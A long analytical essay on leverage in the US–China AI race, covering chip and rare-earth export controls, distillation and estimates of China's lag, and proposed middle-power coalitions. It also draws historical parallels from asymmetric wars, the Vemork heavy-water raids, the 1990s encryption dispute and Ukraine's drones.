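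ASML's position may strengthen as demand for AI chips grows. Dylan estimates that ASML makes around 70 EUV machines a year and expects the company to become a major bottleneck for AI. Sim and colleagues give a lower figure of about 40 of "the most advanced systems" sold each year, at roughly $220 million or more each. ASML's net profit rose to €5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, from €2.1 billion a year earlier. When machines are scarce, any interruption hurts American companies more, and the Dutch could make a milder threat than halting supply, such as moving those companies down the queue. But scarcity would also give Washington more reason to tighten its own control.

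A group of middle powers might solve the problem of retaliation. *The Future's Not Set*, a short essay by guywj from June 2026, proposes a coalition that pools its chokepoints to bargain for access to American frontier AI. The list of assets, taken from an article by Judith Dada in *The Economist*, includes Dutch lithography, South Korean memory chips, Japanese chipmaking equipment, and energy from Canada and Norway. Leicht's *The Moonshot* describes the alternative, a joint frontier project with an estimated cost of $500 billion. A bargaining coalition would be much cheaper, and its members could turn to the larger project if bargaining failed.

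If advanced chips need every one of these inputs, a single determined supplier can interrupt production on its own. A coalition could hold out longer, because its members could share the losses, compensate any member the United States punished, and respond together. Even if other members left, a single essential supplier could still block production, but it would then be as exposed as the Netherlands is now.

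The United States would try to divide such a group, as guywj acknowledges. This is easier in Europe because export controls are a national power under EU law, so Washington can deal with each capital separately. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) lists other ways Washington might respond, including conditions on chip licences, pressure through security ties, and trade measures against semiconductors. Many of the likely members already belong to Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain group. In August 2026, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter telling Pax Silica members they could not also join overlapping initiatives with conflicting expectations.

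Brookings advises middle powers not to use their supply positions as leverage, and to develop alternatives such as portable software, shared chip stocks and joint purchasing. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four approaches: specialising in one part of the supply chain, aligning with a superpower, sharing sovereignty with other countries, and hedging by using AI from several countries. The Netherlands has specialised about as successfully as any country could, and its experience suggests that specialising without strong partners brings income more reliably than influence.

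### A coalition against superintelligence

Some advocates want middle powers to work together to stop anyone from building superintelligence, instead of bargaining for a share of frontier AI. Under their plan, middle powers would sign a binding agreement without waiting for the United States or China. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them. If a country continued dangerous research, members would first tighten export controls, then impose sanctions, and finally isolate it completely from their economies. In extreme cases, they could claim a right of self-defence.

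All members would impose each penalty together, so that the target could not easily retaliate against one of them. The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of both the world's economic output and its population. Its designers hope that staying out would become more damaging as others joined, until one superpower preferred to join and help isolate the other.

That threshold measures a coalition's size, not its control of chokepoints. A coalition could reach it without the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea or Taiwan, but would then have little control over the supply of chips. Taiwan is an especially unlikely member, because the plan could require it to embargo the country it relies on most for protection against China.

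Another difficulty is that the plan needs a separate system for verifying that countries comply, such as the one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to the draft, its methods for detecting secret violations would not prevent open ones. If a superpower announced that it was going ahead, the coalition would have to rely on its penalties.

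An embargo on lithography would also work slowly. Chipmakers could not expand their most advanced production without new machines, but existing factories could keep running for a time and existing data centres would keep their chips. Withdrawing ASML's engineers would work faster, because the machines need expert maintenance. Even so, a government that expected to reach superintelligence within a year or two might get there with the chips it already had, and the threat of an embargo could make it hurry.

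The plan's designers accept that complete isolation might fail once a superpower believes total victory is near, so they want governments to act early. But early on, governments would face the near-term consequences of defying a superpower to prevent a danger that still looks remote. The Dutch were unwilling to accept such consequences even over a few models of an older machine.

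## Chip and rare-earth controls: what they did to the pace of the race

American law covers much more of the chip supply chain than Dutch law does, and since 2022 the United States has used its law to limit China's supply of AI chips. If any state can change a technological race by denying a rival an input, the effect should be visible in this case.

### Four years of chip controls

| Date | What the US government did |
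|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences to sell China Nvidia's best AI chips, the A100 and H100, and advanced chipmaking equipment |
| October 2023 | Extended the rule to the A800 and H800, cut-down versions that Nvidia had designed to fit the first limits |
| December 2024 | Banned sales of the fast memory that AI chips need |
| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20, Nvidia's next chip for China |
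| August 2025 | Approved H20 sales in return for a share of the revenue |
| January 2026 | Opened the way for sales of the H200, a much stronger chip |
| November 2026 | Restricted the renting of advanced chips abroad to Chinese companies |

The H20 reversal undid a ban that was only a few months old, but the H200 decision went further. It allowed exports of up to half of what American customers bought, or about 890,000 chips according to IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that this could give Chinese labs about four times as much AI computing power as China could manufacture itself that year. However, the Chinese government told its AI companies to hold off on buying the chips, to protect its own chipmakers, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

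Chinese companies could also legally rent chips they could not buy. Tencent had a deal with the American company Oracle, and ByteDance ran a cluster in Norway, but most of the rented computing power was in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with their training data on hard drives that filled their suitcases, because sending it over the internet could have taken months.

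The Commerce Department moved to restrict such remote access on 16 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence for chips bound for any data centre worldwide that gives a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Officials will decide applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so the rule could prove strict or lenient.

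### How far behind China is

The usual measure of the controls' effect is how long Chinese models lag behind American ones. Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. For each day since 2023, it takes the best Chinese score and calculates how long ago the best American score was last at or below that level, treating scores within one point as equal. Through December 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to fourteen.

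In mid-December 2025, for example, the best Chinese score was 145.3. OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8 when it came out on 16 April, so the gap was eight months. The gap would have grown by a day every day until a better Chinese model appeared, then dropped at once. A single reading can therefore mislead, because it depends on who released a model last.

The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this a backward-looking gap. A lead is the time the follower still needs to reach today's frontier. The two are equal if both sides advance at the same steady speed. But if a chip shortage is slowing China, it will need longer to catch up than the backward-looking gap suggests.

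Most estimates of China's lag in 2026 are slightly lower than Epoch's average. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and which are mostly Chinese, have trailed closed American models by an average of four months since January. The UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Innovations Like Kimi K3*. China therefore seems to have gained ground during the fourth year of controls meant to hold it back.

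### What the chips alone should be worth

One explanation is that the controls worked but China made up the difference through distillation. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, reports IFP's estimate that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capability has risen with computing power in the past, that advantage alone should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation recovers 6.5 of those months for the Chinese labs, which 80,000 Hours equates to having four times as many chips.

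The figures fit a simple formula. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of the compute ratio is worth 13/4 = 3.25 months:

lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(compute ratio)

A fourfold gain from distillation is two doublings, or 6.5 months. Taking that from 13 leaves 6.5, close to the gap that researchers observe.

Distillation saves computing power because a follower can train on a stronger model's solutions instead of finding its own. American companies now spend more than half of their computing power on methods related to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and learns from what works. *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, an article from *The Economist* carried by *Hindustan Times*, reports that a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after DeepSeek trained it on 800,000 examples from its strongest model. In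 September 2026, Anthropic said that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

Distillation is one form of drafting, a term from cycling for riding close behind someone else to face less wind and keep up with less effort. ChinaTalk lists several other forms. Chinese labs adopt efficiency gains that American labs have already proved. They can buy training data and practice tasks for reinforcement learning months later, for far less money. Spies steal secrets, and ideas spread through blog posts and parties in San Francisco.

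Even knowing that something is possible can help followers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. ChinaTalk therefore thinks drafting as a whole is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months.

Copying the leader can bring a follower close but is much less useful for passing it. Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, reportedly gave this as a reason for forbidding his AI division to distil other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* quotes a paraphrase of him saying that copying Claude would at best let ByteDance keep closing the gap.

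### How firm the estimate is

IFP's result depends heavily on the compute ratio, which nobody can observe directly. Official records omit smuggled chips. Prosecutors have described a network that moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth, but nobody knows what share of all smuggling that represents. Chinese companies also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026 to use for AI, mostly cards intended for gaming and design. If Chinese labs had twice the computing power that IFP assumes, the ratio would be 8 and the expected lead just under 10 months.

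Measuring the gap by release dates understates the American lead. Epoch dates a model from its public release, but OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best models internally for months first, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead for this reason. The table shows how much of the expected lead remains for drafting to explain under each assumption.

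| Assumption | Lead expected from compute | Actual lead | Left for drafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP's figures | 13 months | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Chinese labs have twice the compute | 9.75 | 6.5 | 3.25 |
| Hidden models add two months | 13 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Both | 9.75 | 8.5 | 1.25 |

IFP calibrated its figure for distillation against evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments, rather than obtaining it by subtraction, so its agreement with the observed gap is some evidence for the figure. But those experiments show how much a weak model gains from a strong one, and a lab close to the frontier probably gains less. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* is also sceptical, describing most distillation as routine data processing and the likely effect of the campaigns that Anthropic reported as very mixed.

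An earlier IFP report, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), put the American advantage in computing power at about 10 to 1 and the lead at 8 months. It cited an industry estimate that stopping distillation would add about 7 months, for a total of about 15, whereas the formula gives only 11 for a tenfold advantage. American AI companies want the government to act against distillation, so they have an interest in a high estimate.

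The most uncertain input is the speed of algorithmic progress. A follower with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power can match an old frontier model once better methods have cut the computing power needed to a sixteenth. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the computing power needed falls 20-fold in a year, with an 80% confidence interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. At 20-fold, the wait is 11 months, close to IFP's 13. At 2-fold it is four years. At 200-fold it is about six months, and distillation would not be needed to explain how quickly the follower catches up.

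A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objected that its high rate comes from a few inefficient models, including Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which later models could easily match with less computing power. Some of the rate probably also comes from later models learning from earlier ones.

A better test began recently, when Anthropic and OpenAI started hiding more of their models' reasoning and blocking suspected copying. Anthropic says early evidence shows a fall of 90% to 99% in the data that distillers collect. If IFP is right and the defences keep working, the Chinese lag should grow towards 13 months. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the lag might reach nine months, and that the Chinese developer Zhipu had delayed releases for lack of chips. But the limits on rented chips arrived at almost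 the same time, so if the lag grows, we won't be able to tell from that alone which of the two measures caused it.

### Slower rival or stronger chip industry?

The evidence that the controls hurt China is strongest for hardware. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites IFP estimates that the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, while Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce between 62,000 and 160,000, or about 1% to 2% of American output. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would make less than half as much as Nvidia. Memory is also an obstacle, since only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 contain Chinese-made memory and the rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes.

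A shortage on this scale limits how widely China can use AI more than it limits the quality of its best model. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* compares computing power to factory equipment: a company with few production lines can still make an excellent product, but not in large quantities. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, DeepSeek was so short of computing power when it released V4 that it struggled to serve large numbers of customers. Comparisons of the best models therefore miss part of the controls' effect.

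The Institute for Progress estimated the American advantage in computing power produced in 2026 at 21 to 49 times if China received no chips from abroad, and at 1.2 to 6.7 times if it could buy Nvidia's H200s freely. By the formula above, the first range gives a lead of 14 to 18 months and the second a lead of 1 to 9 months, before any distillation. Strict controls would therefore add at least five months to the American lead. This is only a rough guide, because the calculation applies a formula for individual labs to one year of national production. China also received many American chips in practice, through purchase, smuggling and rental, and 80,000 Hours expects them to provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027.

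The opposing argument is that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers they could not have won on their own. Chinese developers prefer Nvidia's chips when they can get them. In July 2025, Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* described Chinese hardware as catching up on paper but having unstable, poorly documented software. Such software improves when demanding customers have to use it, and DeepSeek is now moving its programs from Nvidia's system to Huawei's. Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, said his company had lost its Chinese market because of the controls, though he had an interest in having them lifted.

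Scarcity may also have pushed Chinese labs to develop techniques for doing more with fewer chips, which DeepSeek became famous for. American labs, which were ahead, can use those techniques too, so they got some of the benefit.

China wanted its own chip industry well before 2022, and made it a goal of its 2015 industrial plan, *Made in China 2025*. The controls may have hastened that project, but they did not start it. So far they have deprived China of far more computing power than they have helped it produce. That could change over time, and if China one day makes enough good chips of its own, the United States will no longer be able to deny it chips.

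None of this shows that the controls slowed the race. American labs set the frontier, and they are also short of chips. 80,000 Hours points out that a chip withheld from China is sold to another buyer, usually an American one. The controls may therefore have sped up the frontier slightly while holding back China, the main follower. They affected who is ahead and by how much. Fist and colleagues want a longer lead partly because it would give American companies room to take more care, though it would not require them to.

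### Controls that depend on other countries

The United States can't enforce its controls alone. The closest precedent for these controls is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan kept militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc between 1949 and 1994. CoCom was an informal agreement rather than a treaty, so each government had to police its own companies.

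*Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes how two companies defeated an export control that the rest of the alliance was observing. In 1987, American analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had much quieter propellers, which made the submarines harder to track. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviet Union the advanced milling machines used to make those propellers.

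The study draws only cautious conclusions about CoCom's overall effect. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export-control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Soon afterwards, the CIA disclosed that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits. The study attributes the Soviet lag mostly to an economy that could not make good use of the technology it obtained. Chinese companies absorb foreign technology well and improve on it, so each leak helps China more than it helped the Soviet Union.

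CoCom's list also kept growing, which made it harder to enforce and gave allies more reason to evade it. The present controls have grown in the same way. They began with a few chips and the machines that make them, and Washington needed Dutch and Japanese cooperation to restrict the machines. Now they extend to data centres in countries that have no dispute with China and earn money from Chinese tenants.

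These countries can make a large difference. Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips after Washington threatened to restrict the country's own supply, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. Thailand was apparently another gap in the controls. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* reports that the White House said the Chinese company Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model there on banned American chips. The November rule extends licensing for advanced chips to five countries, including Thailand and Malaysia.

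### China's answer

China also has a chokepoint in rare earths, a group of metals used in products such as the strong magnets in cars, aircraft and missiles. China mines more than 60% of the world's rare earths and does 90% of the processing (Natalucci and Rebucci, 2026, *Chips & tokens at the fault lines*). Most ore from other countries also passes through China, so Chinese export controls can restrict the world's supply.

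On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced a large new tariff, China began to require export licences for seven medium and heavy rare earths. American manufacturers soon ran short, and Ford stopped production at its Chicago plant for a week in May because it lacked rare-earth magnets. AI companies suffered little directly. China was putting pressure on the American government through carmakers and the arms industry rather than through the labs it was competing with.

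By August, the United States had cut its tariffs, withdrawn a Biden-era technology rule, eased restrictions on chip-design software and approved exports of the H20 chip. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July that the H20 approval was part of the deal over magnets. But the H20 and software restrictions were only a few months old, so in easing them Washington mainly reversed its own recent measures. China kept its April licensing rules in force.

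A second round began on 29 September, when the Commerce Department extended its restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by one already on its lists. This closed a loophole that Huawei had used. Ten days later, China announced its broadest export controls yet. One of them copied the American method of controlling foreign products that contain American technology, and would have covered goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1% of their value. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan on 30 October, both governments suspended their new measures until November 2026 but did not repeal them.

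The best evidence of Chinese leverage is the ownership rule, which the United States suspended in a direct exchange within weeks of the threat. Washington's decision to allow H200 sales came soon after the truce, but it is harder to attribute to rare earths. Nvidia had lobbied for more access to China, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, favoured looser rules anyway.

China could do what the Netherlands could not because it could bear the consequences. It doesn't rely on the United States for its defence, and its economy is large enough to survive a long dispute. It also carried out its threat, so the Americans knew it was willing to. Natalucci and Rebucci report that other countries need at least five years to process enough rare earths for themselves, even with generous investment. China is probably five to ten years from making its own extreme ultraviolet machines or chip-design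 software. Each side can therefore hurt the other for the rest of this decade, and both have reason to avoid a complete break.

The rare-earth controls affected the AI race mainly by limiting how far the United States could tighten its chip controls. That limit was partial, since Washington still issued the rule on rented chips in November 2026, the month the Busan suspensions were due to end. The rule closes the largest channel through which Chinese labs had been getting American computing power.

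## Local resistance to stronger powers

Most opponents of a great power can't retaliate on China's scale, but weaker sides have won many wars. Those wars are the largest body of evidence on what a small, determined actor can do against a much stronger one.

### Who wins unequal wars

Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, explained these victories by what each side had at stake. Because the foreign army occupies the insurgents' country and they can't invade its homeland, the war is total for them and limited for the foreign power, whose government can't mobilise fully for a war that doesn't threaten its survival. At the peak of the ground war in 1968, American troops in Vietnam made up only about 0.25 per cent of the US population. The insurgents can win without destroying the foreign army if they keep fighting until politics in its home country forces it to leave. In Algeria,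 France gave up the war a few years after its army broke the rebels' network in the capital, even though the rebels never regained the military initiative.

In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2001) accepted that political pressure at home can end a strong state's war against a weaker opponent, but doubted that unequal stakes explain who wins. Strong states often behave as though their survival depended on a distant war, and unequal stakes can't explain why some of these wars end quickly and others drag on. He argued that the outcome depends on how the two sides' strategies interact.

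To test this, he took wars since 1800 from the Correlates of War, a standard dataset, and measured each side's power as its population multiplied by the size of its armed forces. He halved the stronger side's figure, because great powers have commitments elsewhere, and kept the wars in which the halved figure was still at least five times the weaker side's. The United States was about 49 times as powerful as North Vietnam on this measure in 1965.

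Arreguín-Toft calls a strategy direct if it aims to destroy the enemy's armed forces and indirect if it aims to break the enemy's will. The stronger side's indirect strategy is what he calls barbarism, chiefly attacks on civilians, and the weaker side's is guerrilla warfare. If both sides use the same approach, nothing offsets the stronger side's advantage. If they use different ones, the weaker side can avoid the enemy's strength and draw the war out. Stronger sides won 76% of the wars with matched strategies, which lasted 2.7 years on average. Weaker sides won 63% of those with mismatched strategies, which lasted 4.9 years on average.

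In a 2005 book with the same title, Arreguín-Toft counted 200 such wars up to 2003. Weaker sides won 28.5% of them, and won steadily more often over time. The last column of the table comes from the 2001 article, which used a slightly shorter list of wars.

| Period | Wars | Weaker side won | Mismatched strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 20.5% | 10.1% |
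| 1900–1949 | 43 | 34.9% | 16.1% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 51.2% | 22.2% |

Arreguín-Toft attributes the rising success of weaker sides to the spread of guerrilla warfare after 1945, but mismatched strategies can account for only a small part of it. If weaker sides win 24% of matched wars and 63% of mismatched ones, the increase in the share of mismatched wars from 6% to 22% would raise their overall success rate by about 6 percentage points, but it rose by 39. The percentages also imply that the dataset has only about 22 mismatched wars, so the 63% represents about 14 victories.

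Arreguín-Toft's coding also favors the weaker side, because he counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side. In 39 of the 173 wars, at least one side used more than one strategy, and he gave each of these wars a single code. Where strategies changed over time, he coded the last phase. But a losing side has a reason to change its strategy, so the last phase is partly a result of how the war was going. He argues that these simplifications hide failures by the stronger side and so make his test harder to pass.

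Souva (2007), in a review of the book, raised the related problem that geography, technology and the type of government all influence the choice of strategy and may also influence who wins. Souva also objected that the book gives one combined result for all matched wars and another for all mismatched ones, so readers can't tell how often guerrilla warfare failed.

Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, criticised the list for mixing four types of conflict. They built a new dataset of 286 insurgencies, all guerrilla wars, and found a similar decline, with great powers defeating about 81% of insurgencies before the First World War and 40% afterwards. This trend is better established than any explanation of it. Lyall and Wilson blame motor vehicles. Older armies took food from the local population and so learned who the insurgents were, whereas mechanised armies bring their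 own supplies and learn much less. MacDonald (2013), in *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion*, instead attributes the decline to the political setting of colonial rule.

### Why a race is harder to resist

Insurgents get what they want when the occupier leaves, but if one racer leaves a technological race, the others carry on. Every extra month of war reduces support for the occupation in the occupier's own country, whereas a racer that loses a month to sabotage may spend more to recover it. The unequal stakes that Mack described may also disappear, because a government that expects a technology to decide its survival won't treat the race as a limited war. Racers are also harder to attack, since insurgents can reach an occupier's soldiers but a racer's laboratories are usually deep in its own territory.

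Local resistance can affect a race if the stronger power depends on something the resisters can reach, as Germany depended on heavy water from occupied Norway. Resisters can also produce a technology of their own that spreads before the stronger power can stop it, as American programmers did with encryption in the 1990s and Ukraine has done with drones since 2022.

### Heavy water in Norway

The historian Mark Walker recounts that the discovery of nuclear fission in Germany in the winter of 1938–39 set off an international race to understand it. German physicists wanted to build a reactor, which could in time have produced plutonium for a bomb. They chose to slow the reactor's neutrons with heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms carry an extra neutron. According to the Nuclear Museum, the first industrial-scale heavy water plant was at Vemork in Norway, and Germany gained control of it when it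 invaded the country in April 1940.

By early 1942 new equipment had raised the plant's heavy water output to 100 kilograms a month, according to *1943 The heroes of Telemark*, a history by Hydro, which owned the plant. Werner Heisenberg, the German project's best-known physicist, thought a reactor would need about five tonnes, which would have taken about four years to produce at that rate.

The first British attempt to attack the Vemork heavy water plant failed in November 1942, when both gliders carrying the soldiers crashed. The Germans executed the survivors. On the night of 27 February 1943, a team of Norwegian commandos trained in Britain broke into the plant without firing a shot. They blew up the cells that produced concentrated heavy water and destroyed about 500 kilograms of it, five months' output. The Germans had the plant running again within months.

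In November 1943 American bombers attacked Vemork, killing more than twenty Norwegian civilians but largely missing the heavy-water equipment in the basement. The Germans then gave up production there and decided to move the remaining stock to Germany. On 20 February 1944, Norwegian saboteurs sank the ferry *Hydro* as it carried this stock across Lake Tinn. Between 18 and 26 people drowned, depending on the account.

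Kurt Diebner, who worked on the project for German Army Ordnance, said after the war that Germany's stock of heavy water had hardly grown from then until 1945. He considered the loss of Norwegian production the main reason Germany never achieved a self-sustaining reactor. Scientific American's *Operation Gunnerside* goes much further, suggesting that the months lost at Vemork may well have prevented a German victory.

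Diebner may be right about the reactor, although he had an obvious interest in blaming the enemy for his project's failure. The larger claim is very doubtful, because a reactor is only one step towards a bomb. The first American reactor ran in December 1942, and the first plutonium bomb exploded 31 months later, after an enormous industrial effort. Even if Germany had had a working reactor when the ferry sank and had then matched the American pace, it would not have had a bomb until September 1946, sixteen months after it surrendered.

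Germany was not going to match that pace, because it had already decided against an industrial bomb programme in 1942. After studying some 400 declassified wartime reports, Walker concluded that the scientists had done their best to make a weapon, but that it had little priority while Germany seemed to be winning. When the war turned against Germany in early 1942, the army wanted weapons it could use soon. Some later historians think the scientists, and even Army Ordnance, held back on purpose so that politicians wouldn't take an interest in a bomb. Either way, the main decision came before the raid. The Nuclear Museum dates the end of significant work on the project to June 1942, although small-scale reactor experiments continued until 1945.

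Germany depended on the heavy-water plant partly because its physicists had mistakenly rejected graphite as an alternative after measuring impure samples. Enrico Fermi used purer graphite for the American reactor, and *A daring raid*, a review in Physics World, notes that graphite was easier to obtain than heavy water and would have served the Germans just as well. If they had understood this, they could have worked around the sabotage.

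The attacks slowed German reactor research, perhaps substantially, but had little or no effect on when Germany could have had a bomb and none on who got one first. They may have mattered more to the Allies, by relieving them of a lasting fear. But the raids did a lot of harm for the sake of this relief, given what some on the Allied side could have known. Signs that Albert Speer, the armaments minister, had decided against a bomb in 1942 stayed secret or were ignored. Physicists also did not tell the planners how many years Heisenberg would need to collect enough heavy water and then extract plutonium. With better information, the Allies could have timed the raids better and avoided the most harmful ones.

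### The dispute over encryption

In the 1990s conflict over encryption, the stronger power was the US government, and its opponents were mostly its own citizens. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, benefits when other people's encryption is weak. American academics had challenged the agency in 1976 by publishing the idea of public-key encryption, which lets people exchange secret messages without first meeting to agree on a key. British government cryptographers had discovered the same principle a few years earlier and kept it secret.

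The government could no longer suppress the idea, so it tried to control products. American law treated strong encryption software as a munition, and companies could generally export it only with keys of 40 bits or fewer. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours by trying possible keys on about 250 computers. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 128-bit key, which companies could use in products sold within the United States, has 2^88 times as many and is far beyond such a search.

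In January 1991, the sponsors of a Senate bill proposed language urging communications companies to ensure that the government could read messages when the law allowed it. In response, Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, hurried to finish PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a program that gave ordinary users strong encryption for their email, and released it for free that June. Copies soon appeared abroad, and the government had no way to recall them. Federal investigators spent three years considering whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition, then dropped the case in January 1996 without bringing charges.

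Zimmermann was nevertheless quite replaceable. The mathematics had been public for more than a decade, and other programmers were already working on encrypted email, so a similar free program would probably have appeared within a year or two. PGP was also too difficult for most people to use. When Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar tested it in 1999, only a third of participants sent a correctly signed and encrypted message within 90 minutes. Zimmermann's main achievement was to show early, and in public, that export law couldn't stop software from spreading abroad.

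In April 1993 the White House proposed a different kind of control, the Clipper chip. The chip would strongly encrypt telephone calls, but two government agencies would each hold half of each chip's key. Investigators with legal authority could combine the halves and listen. To make this possible, the chip would send a block of data with each call, identifying the chip and containing the call's key in encrypted form. A receiving chip would not work unless the block passed a check.

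In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, discovered that the check was only 16 bits long, so a random block had a one-in-65,536 chance of passing. A computer trying one block after another would take about 42 minutes on average to find a false one that passed. Two users could then use the chip's strong encryption while investigators recovered nothing useful.

The flaw made the front page of *The New York Times*, and seven weeks later Vice President Al Gore signalled that the government would look for alternatives to Clipper for computer networks. Gore announced the retreat in a letter to Maria Cantwell, a member of Congress who was pressing the software industry's case for freer exports. Blaze probably hastened Clipper's end, but the product was already failing because hardly anyone outside government wanted to buy it. Foreign customers in particular had no reason to choose a telephone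 to which the US government held the keys. The flaw was a less serious problem, since engineers could have fixed it with a longer check, and people who wanted to evade the system could already do so by encrypting their messages before the chip did.

The court cases are harder to assess. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued the government in 1995 with the help of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. He argued that source code is a form of speech and that requiring a licence to publish it violated the First Amendment. A federal judge agreed, and a panel of appeal judges upheld the ruling in May 1999. The full appeal court then set aside the panel's decision to rehear the case. The government let Phil Karn export a book containing encryption code, but not a disk containing the same code. He sued and lost in the district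 court.

US export rules on encryption were costing companies sales. Netscape had to offer one version of its browser at home and a weaker one abroad, where its competitors faced no such limit. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of them with strong encryption. More than 250 members of the House, over half the chamber, co-sponsored a bill to free encryption exports. In September the White House announced that it would relax the rules, and from January 2000 companies could export retail products with keys of any length after a government review.

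Bernstein's victory came only four months before that announcement, so it may have contributed. But the case concerned a programmer's right to publish source code, while the most important change was for companies selling finished products. Industry pressure explains that change better. The new rules also lifted most restrictions on publicly available source code, and the litigation probably had more influence on that change.

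Opponents of government controls on encryption changed the direction of the technology. Strong encryption without a government key became normal in American products, and it spread abroad perhaps a few years earlier than it would have under the old rules. Individuals supplied arguments, test cases and early software, but most people got strong encryption from companies that built it into browsers and, later, messaging services.

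The NSA adapted by trying to weaken commercial encryption covertly, as part of a programme that cost about $250 million a year, according to documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013. The export rules also did lasting damage to security. In 2015 researchers found that many web servers still accepted the old export-strength keys, and that attackers could make a browser and a server use them.

### Ukraine's drones

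Ukraine is much harder to explain with Mack's theory than Vietnam or Algeria, because Russia borders it and has mobilised for the war on a large scale. It is also the only one of the three where the weaker side competed in the technology.

When Russia began its full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine had a few dozen Turkish military drones and a growing number of Chinese hobby drones that volunteers bought for scouting. Soldiers short of artillery shells then started attaching explosives to racing drones. Pilots steer these first-person-view (FPV) drones into their targets while wearing goggles that show the view from the drone's camera. An FPV drone costs around $500, compared with millions for a tank.

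Ukraine turned this improvisation into an industry. Its defence ministry said it bought more than 1.5 million FPV drones in 2024 and planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025. Ukraine let many small companies compete and change their designs every few weeks in response to soldiers' complaints. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, estimated in February 2025 that tactical drones caused 60% to 70% of Russia's equipment losses. It also found that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's FPV drones never reached their targets, mostly because of jamming and technical faults. If 30% arrive, each arrival costs about $1,700, which is still cheap even though it may take several to destroy one tank.

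Russia copied the method with a larger industrial base. President Putin said that Russian forces received about 140,000 drones in 2023 and more than 1.5 million in 2024. Both governments have reasons to exaggerate and may count different things, but the Russian increase was clearly very large. Ukraine set up a separate branch of its armed forces for unmanned systems in 2024, about a year and a half before Russia announced its own in November 2025.

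Ukraine, the weaker side, also lost the initiative. In 2024 Russia was the first to use large numbers of FPV drones that trail an optical fibre. The pilot's commands travel through the fibre instead of by radio, so jamming has no effect. In early 2025 Russian units used these drones to attack the supply roads of Ukrainian troops holding part of Russia's Kursk region, and Ukraine lost most of that territory in March. By then, Ukrainian manufacturers were producing their own fibre-guided drones.

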